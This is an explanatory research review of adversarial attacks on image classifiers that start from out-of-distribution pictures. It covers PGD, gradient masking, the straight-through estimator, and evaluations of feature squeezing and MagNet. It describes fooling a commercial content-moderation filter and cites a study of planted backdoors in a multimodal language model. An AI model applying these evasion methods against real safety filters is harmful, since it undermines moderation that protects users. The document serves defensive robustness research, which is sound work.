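# Whether adversarial defences hold against out-of-distribution adversarial inputs

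## What an out-of-distribution adversarial input is and how defences are tested against it

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from a large set of labelled pictures. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a small, deliberate change to a picture, often too faint for a person to see, can make a network put it in a different class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they have proposed many defences that aim to prevent the error or at least flag it.

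Tests of these defences nearly always start with pictures from the classifier's own test set. The tester slightly alters each picture, such as a photograph of a cat, and counts how often the network misclassifies the result. A real attacker can upload any picture, and a network with ten classes will assign even a mushroom, a handwritten 7 or television static to one of them. A defence may therefore withstand altered test pictures but fail when the attacker starts with an out-of-distribution picture, one that fits none of the network's classes. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison of the two cases in *Better the Devil you Know*. They attacked the same networks from both kinds of starting picture, and against some defences attacks starting from out-of-distribution pictures succeeded several times as often.

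### Classifiers, confidence and adversarial examples

Before it reports a class, a network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier reports the class with the highest probability and uses that probability as its confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and −1, softmax gives 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, so the classifier reports the first class with confidence 0.705. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the classifier has to divide them among the classes it was trained on, whatever the picture shows, unless a designer adds a "none of these" class or a separate check.

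An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a targeted adversarial example as an input close to a valid input $x$ that the network assigns to a chosen class $t$, where $t$ is not the correct class of $x$. For images, the usual measure of closeness is the $L_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit on this distance is the perturbation budget, epsilon. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8. Some attacks instead use the $L_2$ distance, the straight-line distance over all pixel values together, which allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image barely changes.

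Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most defences limit the attacker to small changes to inputs from the data-generating distribution, in practice the test set. The reasoning is that a small change does not alter an input's true class, so if the model's answer changes, it must be a mistake.

### Starting from outside the distribution

The formal definition drops the second half of that restriction. Suppose that the training images follow a distribution $P_{in}$ over the space of all possible images. An in-distribution input is a draw from $P_{in}$. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a draw from some other distribution $P_{out}$ whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, handwritten digits meet the definition, and so do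 photographs of buildings. An OOD adversarial input is then

$$\tilde{x} = x_{OOD} + \delta, \qquad x_{OOD} \sim P_{out}, \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = T$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ the classifier and $T$ the class that the attacker has chosen from the classifier's list.

An early precedent is the "fooling images" that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their evolutionary algorithm repeatedly made random changes to images and kept whichever version the network scored highest for a class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced static-like patterns that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Images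 built from regular, repeating patterns fooled it more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and his co-authors set no perturbation budget, which would limit how far an image could move from its starting picture, so their result shows that such images exist but not how close they are to an arbitrary starting picture. Later work has also started from noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) applies an attack from random noise to large pretrained vision models, and leaves the effect of other starting images, including natural photographs, to future work.

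A network will misclassify an OOD input even without a perturbation, so Sehwag and colleagues measured what an attacker gains by adding one. They took a network with 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, drew 1,000 images from an OOD dataset for each target class, and averaged the probability that the network gave to that class. The table shows the lowest and highest of the ten class averages, before and after an attack.

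| Source of the images | Unmodified: lowest class | Unmodified: highest class | Attacked: lowest class | Attacked: highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Internet photographs | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

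An attacker who wants "cat" and submits unmodified photographs will mostly get something else, and some classes hardly ever come up. With the attack, every class is available at near-certain confidence. These figures reflect the attacker's choice of class more than the network's confidence. Since the ten probabilities for an image add up to one, a highest average of 0.17 mainly shows that the network spread its guesses widely over the classes. For confidence itself, Sehwag and colleagues give a mean of 0.53 for unmodified OOD images, against 0.99 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A mean of 0.53 is low enough for a detector that rejects unconfident answers to catch many of the OOD images, but it is still far above the 0.1 that would result if the network rated all ten classes equally likely. Gaussian noise is an exception, because the network assigned it to one class with an average probability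 of 0.97, so the attacker lacks only the choice of class.

### How the attack works

The attacker's problem is to find an image $\tilde{x}$ with $f(\tilde{x}) = T$ while the distance from $\tilde{x}$ to the starting image $x$ stays within epsilon. The condition is all-or-nothing, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow, so attackers replace it with a loss: a number that falls smoothly as the image gets closer to the target class. Sehwag and colleagues used two losses. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target's probability,

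$$L_{xent} = -\log p_T$$

and the logit loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner, compares raw scores:

$$L_{CW} = \max\left(\max_{i \neq T} z_i - z_T,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. When it is negative, the model classifies the input as the target. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target's score must exceed the others before the attacker stops optimising, so a larger $\kappa$ produces more confident misclassifications.

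For the three logits from before, 2, 1 and −1, with the third class as the target, cross-entropy is −log 0.035, or about 3.35, and the logit loss is 2 − (−1) = 3. If the attack moves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 4, the target's probability rises to about 0.93, cross-entropy falls to about 0.08, and the target's logit is 3 above the next largest. With $\kappa = 0$, the logit loss would have stopped falling at zero, when the target's logit equalled the largest of the others. With $\kappa = 5$, it would be −3 and could still fall to −5.

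The choice of loss can matter a good deal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found that attacks using cross-entropy, the worst, needed perturbations three times as large as attacks using a logit difference, the best. This ranking is based on the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and it does not necessarily hold for attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. In most of the fixed-budget tests by Sehwag and colleagues, cross-entropy did as well as the logit loss or slightly better.

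To lower the loss they used projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, then clips the result back inside the budget:

$$\tilde{x}^{\,t} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x}^{\,t-1} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla L(\tilde{x}^{\,t-1}, T)\right)\right)$$

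Here $\Pi$ is the clipping and $\tilde{x}^{\,0}$ is the starting image.

With a budget of 8, PGD can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. Suppose the step size is 5 and the gradient for this pixel is +0.02 at the first step. Brightening the pixel would raise the loss, so PGD darkens it to 115, which is within the budget. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the new image and gets +0.003. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it again lowers the value by 5, to 110, and clipping brings it back up to 112. The value stays at 112 until the gradient changes sign. Every other pixel value in the image is updated and clipped in the same way at the same time. Together, thousands of shifts too small to see can change the logits substantially.

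Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. They restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image, and the final losses were nearly identical. This is good evidence, but all the images came from the evaluation sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so we would still need to check whether the loss behaves as smoothly around a picture of static.

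### Why a budget still matters without a true class

The usual argument for a small perturbation budget, that it preserves the input's true class, doesn't apply to OOD inputs. An image of static, for example, has no true class, so the label "cat" is wrong both before and after the perturbation. Sehwag and colleagues kept the budget anyway, for two reasons.

An attacker may keep to a perturbation budget to preserve what the picture shows. A logo on a street must still look like a logo, and someone who wants a filter to block harmless pictures must not turn them into harmful ones. This reason does not apply to noise, which has no recognisable content, so there the attacker could ignore the budget and succeed more often. The budget also lets testers measure robustness. If attacks succeed within a distance of 8 from nearly any starting image, inputs that trigger the chosen class lie close to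 nearly every image, and the network is less robust than one where attacks need a distance of 60. Using the same budget also makes the comparison between in-distribution and OOD starting images fair.

Defences can be compared only if the attacker's distortion is limited. With unlimited distortion, any classifier should have zero robustness, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For example, the attacker could paint a real cat over the static, which would make "cat" the correct label.

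A defence's threat model states what an attacker may know and do, and most threat models cover only small changes to test images. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model can be useful research but does not count as breaking the defence. By that standard, an attack that succeeds from Gaussian noise shows the limits of a defence's claim but does not refute it. Sehwag and colleagues reply that deployed systems receive arbitrary inputs, so the limit matters to anyone who relies on the system. Both points can be true, and the second matters when choosing a defence.

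### The design of the 2019 comparison

Sehwag and colleagues attacked 11 networks: three trained on MNIST, six on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Some had no defence, and others came from earlier papers on particular defences. Test accuracy ranged from 98.2% to 99.4% on MNIST and from 66.2% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10, and was 60.5% and 70.4% for the two ImageNet networks. For each training dataset, the attacker took OOD starting images from the other five datasets in the table below, called the source datasets.

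| Dataset | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in 10 classes; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images | Training and source |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in 10 classes; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images | Training and source |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes; about 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation images | Training and source |
| VOC12 | Photographs from the Pascal Visual Object Classes challenge | Source only |
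| Internet photographs | 10,000 random natural photographs from the Picsum service | Source only |
| Gaussian noise | 10,000 images; each pixel value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 127 and standard deviation 50 | Source only |

The source images were chosen so that their labels did not overlap with those of the training set. Otherwise, an ImageNet truck could be used as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 network, even though CIFAR-10 has a truck class. This separation is harder to guarantee for random internet photographs because they have no class labels.

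The attacks ran for 100 to 1,000 PGD steps. Most converged within 100, and the experimenters stopped the others when the loss levelled off. The budget was 8 for most CIFAR-10 tests and 16 for ImageNet. For MNIST, which conventionally uses a scale of 0 to 1, it was 0.3 or 0.1. The attacker nearly always had white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network and any defence.

Every attack was targeted, since untargeted attacks make little sense for an OOD input, which has no correct class to move away from. The experimenters used two kinds of target. A random target is any class other than the one the network already predicts. A least-likely target is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for that image, and it is much harder to reach. The main measure is the target success rate, the share of attacked images that the network assigns to the chosen class. If the defence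 includes a detector, the image must also get past it to count as a success. The study also reports mean confidence, but for attacked images this average covers only the successes, so it can be high even when the success rate is low.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the success rate with random targets climbed quickly to 100% as the budget grew towards 8, for both OOD starting images and CIFAR-10 test images. Mean confidence on the successful attacks was 1.00 for CIFAR-10 images and for ImageNet images, the OOD source for which the study gives the figure. The published curves cover a single network, but the result is unsurprising because PGD succeeds against an undefended network from almost any starting image. Since OOD images showed no general advantage on the undefended network, any gap between the two kinds of starting image in later comparisons has to come from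 the defence or from the way the attack interacts with it.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave two demonstrations of why an attacker might prefer OOD images. In the first, the attacker alters roadside objects that are not traffic signs and leaves the real signs alone. Printed logos and custom signs fooled a sign classifier with 98.5% test accuracy into reporting a traffic sign of the attacker's choice, and the custom signs succeeded 95.2% of the time. The second demonstration attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. The service first rated thirty harmless images (digits, pictures of clothing and noise) "safe". After the attack, it rated them "explicit", "gore", "drugs" or "suggestive", as the attacker chose, with a mean confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to overwhelm human moderators with false alarms. Neither demonstration compares OOD with in-distribution starting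 images, and the custom signs had no perturbation budget, so the results show only why an attacker might use OOD images and that such attacks are feasible. A workshop paper from the same group, Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues (2019), *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*, focuses on detectors of unfamiliar inputs and on adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images.

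### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

PGD depends on the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial inputs, which is called gradient masking. The simplest cause is rounding. When a network is almost completely certain of the true class, the cross-entropy gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and an attacker can't use it to push the image away from that class. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network on which the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value and PGD had almost no success. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack work again, although this doesn't change the network's predictions. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same kind of rounding failure in networks trained on voting data.

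Other defences mask gradients through their structure, whether or not this was intended. They may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values, add fresh randomness at every run, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes as it is computed backwards through them. Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on such effects, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. To attack a defence containing a step with no usable derivative, they ran the defence unchanged to compute the output, but replaced that step with a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. If the step is meant to return nearly the same image it receives, a function that returns its input unchanged is often a good enough substitute.

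Athalye and colleagues also list signs that something is wrong with a test: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with it, random guessing finds adversarial inputs that PGD misses, or attacks succeed less than 100% of the time even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, since standard attacks with default settings have only been shown to work against older defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had already run attacks they regarded as adaptive. This required no new techniques, only a loss suited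 to each defence and careful tuning.

When an attack starts from an OOD image, a low success rate could reflect poor gradients rather than a robust network. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress and rebuild the image, found that one defence did well against attacks using the true gradient but failed against those using a substitute, which is the classic pattern of gradient masking. A second defence held up under both, and the true gradient usually gave the stronger attack. At a perturbation budget of 16, however, the substitute was sometimes stronger. The proposed explanation is that heavily perturbed images drift out of distribution, where true gradients are less informative. If that is right, an attack that starts from an OOD image may have poor gradients from its first step.

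### A success rate is a lower bound

Anyone can check an adversarial input that an attack finds, but the attack may miss others. The measured success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the network's vulnerability. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe models that are obscure to an attacker without being robust. They reduced the accuracy of several defences to near zero with attacks that use no gradients.

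Counting every image that at least one attack breaks gives a tighter bound on the worst case than reporting only the most successful attack. If two attacks each break a different 30% of the images, the first method gives 60% and the second gives 30%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends the first method and points out that its result is still a lower bound on the true worst case.

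The choice of images limits a test as much as the choice of attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, chosen from those near a boundary between classes, and then adversarially trained a network. A standard attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. On the mislabelled images whose wrong labels the network had learned, a perturbation within the same budget restored the original class in 91.1% of cases. This gives an idea of how much a fixed test set can miss, but it doesn't estimate the success rate on ordinary images, because the mislabelled images were deliberately made fragile and the attack aimed for the class that the picture really shows.

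Suppose that an attack succeeds on 20% of in-distribution starting images and 80% of OOD ones. The defence can be beaten on at least 80% of the OOD images, but the 60-point gap is less certain because a better attack might raise the 20%. If the OOD figure is the lower of the two, the tester has to rule out a failed attack before crediting the defence.

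## Feature squeezing: simplifying the image and comparing predictions

A digital photograph holds more detail than a classifier needs. Each colour value can usually take 256 levels, yet most people would struggle to tell such a picture from a version with only 16. An attacker can hide a perturbation in the surplus detail. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed a defence that removes this detail and checks whether the prediction changes. The system classifies the submitted image and one or more simplified copies, then rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. The defence needs no retraining because the network stays the same, and it adds only a few extra runs per image.

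### Three ways to simplify an image

Xu and colleagues call each simplifying step a squeezer. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a smaller number of levels. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, reduction to $b$ bits gives

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^b - 1)\,x\right)}{2^b - 1}$$

Five bits allow 32 levels, which are about 8.2 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Dividing a pixel value of 123 by 255 and multiplying by 31 gives 14.95, which rounds to level 15. If an attacker raises the pixel to 126, the result is 15.3, which also rounds to 15, so the perturbation disappears from the squeezed copy.

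Rounding can also help the attacker. All values from 120 to 127 round to level 15, so a pixel at 120 has to fall by only 1 to round to level 14, which changes its value in the squeezed copy by 8.2.

For MNIST, Xu and colleagues reduce each pixel to a single bit, making it black or white with a cutoff at 0.5. Handwritten digits are already nearly black and white, so they hardly change. A perturbation of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8.

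Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose a 2×2 window holds the values 10, 11, 12 and 250, and the 250 is a pixel the attacker has turned almost white. The two middle values are 11 and 12, and the implementation takes the larger, so the bright pixel becomes 12. For each small patch, non-local smoothing searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them, which cancels out random noise but keeps edges sharp.

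The squeezers suit different attacks because rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing removes large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on an attack by Carlini and Wagner that alters as few pixels as possible. Accuracy was 0% without a defence, 7% after rounding to four bits and 88% after median smoothing.

### From predictions to a decision

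To compare two predictions, the detector adds up the absolute differences between their class probabilities, a measure called the $L_1$ distance. With several squeezers $g_1, g_2, \dots$, it takes the largest of the distances:

$$s(x) = \max_k \left\lVert p(x) - p(g_k(x)) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives for image $x$. The score is 0 if the predictions agree exactly and 2 if the network is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. For example, if the probabilities for three classes are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 on the original image and 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 on the squeezed copy, the score is 0.75 + 0.74 + 0.01 = 1.50.

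The defender sets the threshold using only clean images and aims to reject at most 5% of them. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so the detector rejects an image if squeezing moves 0.15% of the probability from one class to another. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.1402, because squeezing also disturbs the predictions on many clean photographs. An attacked CIFAR-10 image can therefore lose more than half of its confidence in the target class after squeezing and still pass.

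The score measures how stable a prediction is under squeezing, regardless of how familiar the image is. A photograph of a mushroom passes a CIFAR-10 detector as long as the network gives much the same answer before and after squeezing. An attacker must therefore find a perturbation that makes the network predict the chosen class for the perturbed image and every squeezed copy, whether the starting image is OOD or from the test set.

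### Detection rates against unaware attackers

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, with 100 images for each attack. The table gives the results for the best combination of squeezers.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful adversarial images detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
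| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2×2 median, non-local smoothing | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2×2 median, non-local smoothing | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

All of these attacks targeted the network without accounting for the squeezers. Even so, on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of the successful images from a simple one-step gradient attack and 55% of those from its many-step version. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because these attacks change the image more than refined attacks do, which look for the smallest perturbation that works. A perturbation that small leaves the image only just inside the wrong class, so a little rounding or smoothing can move it back out.

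A later retest supports this explanation. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) again used attackers who did not know about the detector. The average detection rate was 94.6% on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the rate was 8.2% with a budget of 8 and 0.2% with a budget of 16. So an attacker could often defeat the detector on colour photographs just by running a standard attack with a larger budget.

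### Adaptive attacks and the straight-through estimator

An attacker who knows about the squeezers can include them in the optimisation, but rounding makes this harder. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, worked around the problem by running two copies of the network side by side, one on the original image and one on the median-smoothed image, and following the gradients of both. They left the rounded version of the image out of the gradient calculation but checked it after every step, and kept an image only if its detection score was below the threshold. Restarting from random points gave the search more chances to find an image that stayed adversarial after rounding.

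The attack found an adversarial version of every correctly classified test image it was run on, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The next table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

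Median smoothing alone did not make attacks any harder. The joint detector roughly tripled the perturbation needed, although on CIFAR-10 the changes were still too small to see. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had a lower average detection score (0.168) than the clean ones (0.225).

Xu et al. disputed how much this showed. He et al. had used a threshold of 0.3076 from an earlier version of the defence. With the final MNIST threshold of 0.0029, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. Many of the resulting images also looked obviously tampered with. When Xu et al. clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less.

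The clipping test probably understates the risk, because the attack was not designed for that limit and clipping cut back its large changes to individual pixels. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) also weakens the objection about visible tampering. It shows that stronger versions of existing attacks got past the joint detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

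Xu and colleagues suggested choosing the rounding cut-off at random so that the attacker could not plan for it. This lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks on MNIST from 68% to 17%. When the attacker optimised against three cut-offs at once, the success rate rose to 46.5%, but the attack required even larger perturbations.

The straight-through estimator, the simplest form of the gradient substitution described earlier, is a more direct way past rounding. The attacker computes the gradient as if the squeezer returned its input unchanged. For a classifier $f$ and a squeezer $g$, Athalye and colleagues write the approximation as

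$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the squeezed image and applies it to the unsqueezed one. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.35, the squeezer reduces the image to one bit, and the attack moves each pixel by 0.1 per step. The squeezed pixel is 0, and the network's gradient at that point indicates that a brighter pixel would help the attacker. The first step raises the pixel to 0.45. The squeezed value is still 0, so the output has not improved. An attack that followed the true gradient, which is zero here, would not have moved the pixel. The second step raises the pixel to 0.55, and the squeezed value jumps to 1, which changes the network's input.

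The attack may need more steps than usual because the substitute gradient is approximate. Athalye and colleagues used this gradient to attack an ImageNet classifier defended by bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, two of five input transformations that another group had tested as defences. Their attacks made the classifier predict the chosen class every time, even against the strongest of the five.

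### Results from out-of-distribution starting images

An attacker can use an unfamiliar image to exploit a squeezer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a picture whose pixels are each set to 0.49 or 0.51, so that it looks uniformly grey. Reducing it to one bit turns each pixel black or white, so the attacker can make any black-and-white drawing appear in the squeezed copy, including a perfect digit. This defeats a one-bit squeezer used on its own. The joint detector should catch it, because the network's predictions for the grey original and the squeezed digit should differ. To evade the detector, the attacker must also make the network classify the grey original as that digit.

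Sehwag and colleagues designed their attack to satisfy both conditions. They used the squeezers that Xu and colleagues recommend, passed gradients through them with the straight-through estimator, and minimised the loss with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Because of the bit-depth reduction, they measured perturbations by $L_2$ distance instead of the usual $L_\infty$. On MNIST, a limit of 0.3 per pixel could never turn a black pixel white, whereas an $L_2$ attack can concentrate most of its distortion on the pixels worth flipping. They chose targets at random, and the table gives the target success rates.

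| Source of the starting images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% (in-distribution) | 100.0% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 100.0% (in-distribution) | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 99.3% | 100.0% | 85.1% (in-distribution) |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Internet photographs | 98.1% | 100.0% | 85.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 25.0% |

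Feature squeezing failed on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against attacks from every source of starting images, and the choice of starting image made almost no difference. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to the underlying networks, which were trained in the ordinary way and had no robustness of their own once the attacker could get useful gradients past the squeezers.

The MNIST column also bears on the earlier dispute. Xu and colleagues reported success rates of 44% and 24% for targeted attacks on a network with the same seven-layer design and no limit on the perturbation. Sehwag and colleagues reached 98.1% from the same kind of image. They chose targets at random, which is easier than targeting the least likely class, and this may account for some of the gap. But if they also kept the recommended threshold, the earlier rates were low mostly because the attack was weak.

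On the ImageNet network, attacks from CIFAR-10 and VOC12 images succeeded about 11 percentage points more often than attacks from ImageNet's own images. Attacks from internet photographs succeeded exactly as often as those from ImageNet, and attacks from noise and digits succeeded far less often. Sehwag and colleagues state no $L_2$ limit for this attack, and with unlimited distortion any image can reach any class. If there was no limit, a success rate of 3.12% means that the optimiser failed to find adversarial images that must exist. The low rate for digits is therefore not good evidence that feature squeezing protects a network from them. The straight-through estimator may partly explain the low rate for noise, since smoothing changes static much more than it changes a photograph, which makes the substitute gradient less accurate.

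The 11-point advantage of CIFAR-10 and VOC12 images is uncertain too, because a better attack might succeed on the remaining 15% of ImageNet images.

### Why the size of the perturbation tells more

When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate doesn't distinguish starting images that are easier to use from harder ones. An attacker without a fixed budget can keep enlarging the perturbation until the image evades the defence, so easy and hard images both count as successes. They differ in the size of the perturbation they need.

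For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Sehwag and colleagues give the average $L_2$ size for in-distribution images and for one OOD source.

| Network | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.67 (MNIST) | 2.12 (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.24 (CIFAR-10) | 1.00 (ImageNet) |

On the MNIST network, photographs needed a perturbation of 2.12, less than half the 5.67 that digits needed. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, these correspond to changes of about 0.08 and 0.20 per pixel on the 0 to 1 scale. On the CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation needed for OOD images was only about a fifth smaller than for in-distribution images. OOD images therefore did give the attacker an advantage over feature squeezing, which the success rates of 98% to 100% did not show.

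One-bit rounding probably causes part of the large gap on MNIST. Most pixels in a digit are close to 0 or 1, so the attacker has to change one by almost 0.5 to flip it, while a photograph has many mid-grey pixels that flip after a small change. The CIFAR-10 network's squeezers round to 32 levels, which treats the two kinds of photograph much more alike, and the gap for that network is small.

These sizes are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. If an attack finds one at a distance of 5.67, a better attack might find a closer one. On CIFAR-10, for example, He and colleagues needed an average perturbation of 0.945 to beat bit-depth reduction alone but only 0.601 to beat the joint detector, which included the same rounding step. An image that passes the joint detector will nearly always fool the rounded copy too, so the attack on rounding alone cannot have found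 the smallest perturbations.

The comparison also lacks a baseline, because Sehwag and colleagues give perturbation sizes only with the squeezers in place. He and colleagues measured the perturbation with and without the squeezers, which shows how much protection the defence adds for test images. Photographs might need smaller perturbations because the squeezers protect them less, or because the undefended network was already easier to fool when the attack started from a photograph.

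### Recent tests of compression, blur and rounding

Researchers still test simple transformations, mostly as baselines for more elaborate defences, and the results follow the same pattern. The most common example is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller. In one test in *Keep It Real*, a classifier defended by JPEG compression was 70.3% accurate on clean images and 65.7% accurate under a black-box attack, which makes the defence look effective. Under white-box PGD, its accuracy fell to 8.7%.

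The straight-through estimator is not always the best choice. In the same test, an attack using it left accuracy at 18.7%, while an attack that used a neural network as the substitute for JPEG lowered accuracy to 5.2%. At a higher attack strength, accuracy was 6.6% and 0.01%, respectively. Sehwag and colleagues used the straight-through estimator in all their tests of feature squeezing, so a better substitute might raise their lower attack success rates on ImageNet.

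*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) uses JPEG as a baseline for compressors that learn from data, and includes an adaptive attack that optimises through a differentiable version of the compression. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests JPEG, blur and rounding against an attacker who has planted a backdoor, a hidden weakness, in a model that handles both images and text, and who perturbs an image to trigger it. When the attacker ignored the defence, rounding to six bits left the attack's success rate unchanged at 98.9%, and rounding to five bits lowered it to 82.0%. When the attacker optimised through the transformations, the success rate was 82.5% to 93.0% against JPEG, 97% to 98% against blur, and about 99% against every level of rounding.

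Compression may even help the attacker. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that discarding information shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier's answer stays the same, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change that answer. The pixel that fell from 120 to 119 shows on a small scale how this can happen, since rounding turned a change of 1 into a change of 8.2.

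Given these newer results, a different choice of rounding, blur or compression is unlikely to make the defence hold against an adaptive attacker. The main evidence on whether OOD images make such an attack easier is still the 2019 comparison, which gives perturbation sizes for only two pairs of datasets.

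## MagNet: reconstructing the image with an autoencoder

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed a defence that learns from the training images what a normal input looks like, whereas feature squeezing simplifies images by the same fixed rules for every task. Its main component is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The autoencoder trains only on ordinary images, so it should copy those well and anything else badly. MagNet rejects an input if the copy differs too much from the original. Otherwise it passes the copy to the classifier in place of the original.

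Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier gets an adversarial input wrong. The input may lie far from the normal data, as when a digit classifier must label a picture with no digit in it. Or it may lie close to the normal data, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet has detectors for the distant inputs and a "reformer" for the near ones. OOD adversarial inputs therefore fall within its stated purpose, which is unusual for a defence. However, Meng and Chen tested MagNet only against attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

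### The detectors and the reformer

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the image into an internal representation, and the decoder turns that representation back into an image. If $ae(x)$ is the copy of image $x$, the reconstruction error is

$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x) \rVert_p$$

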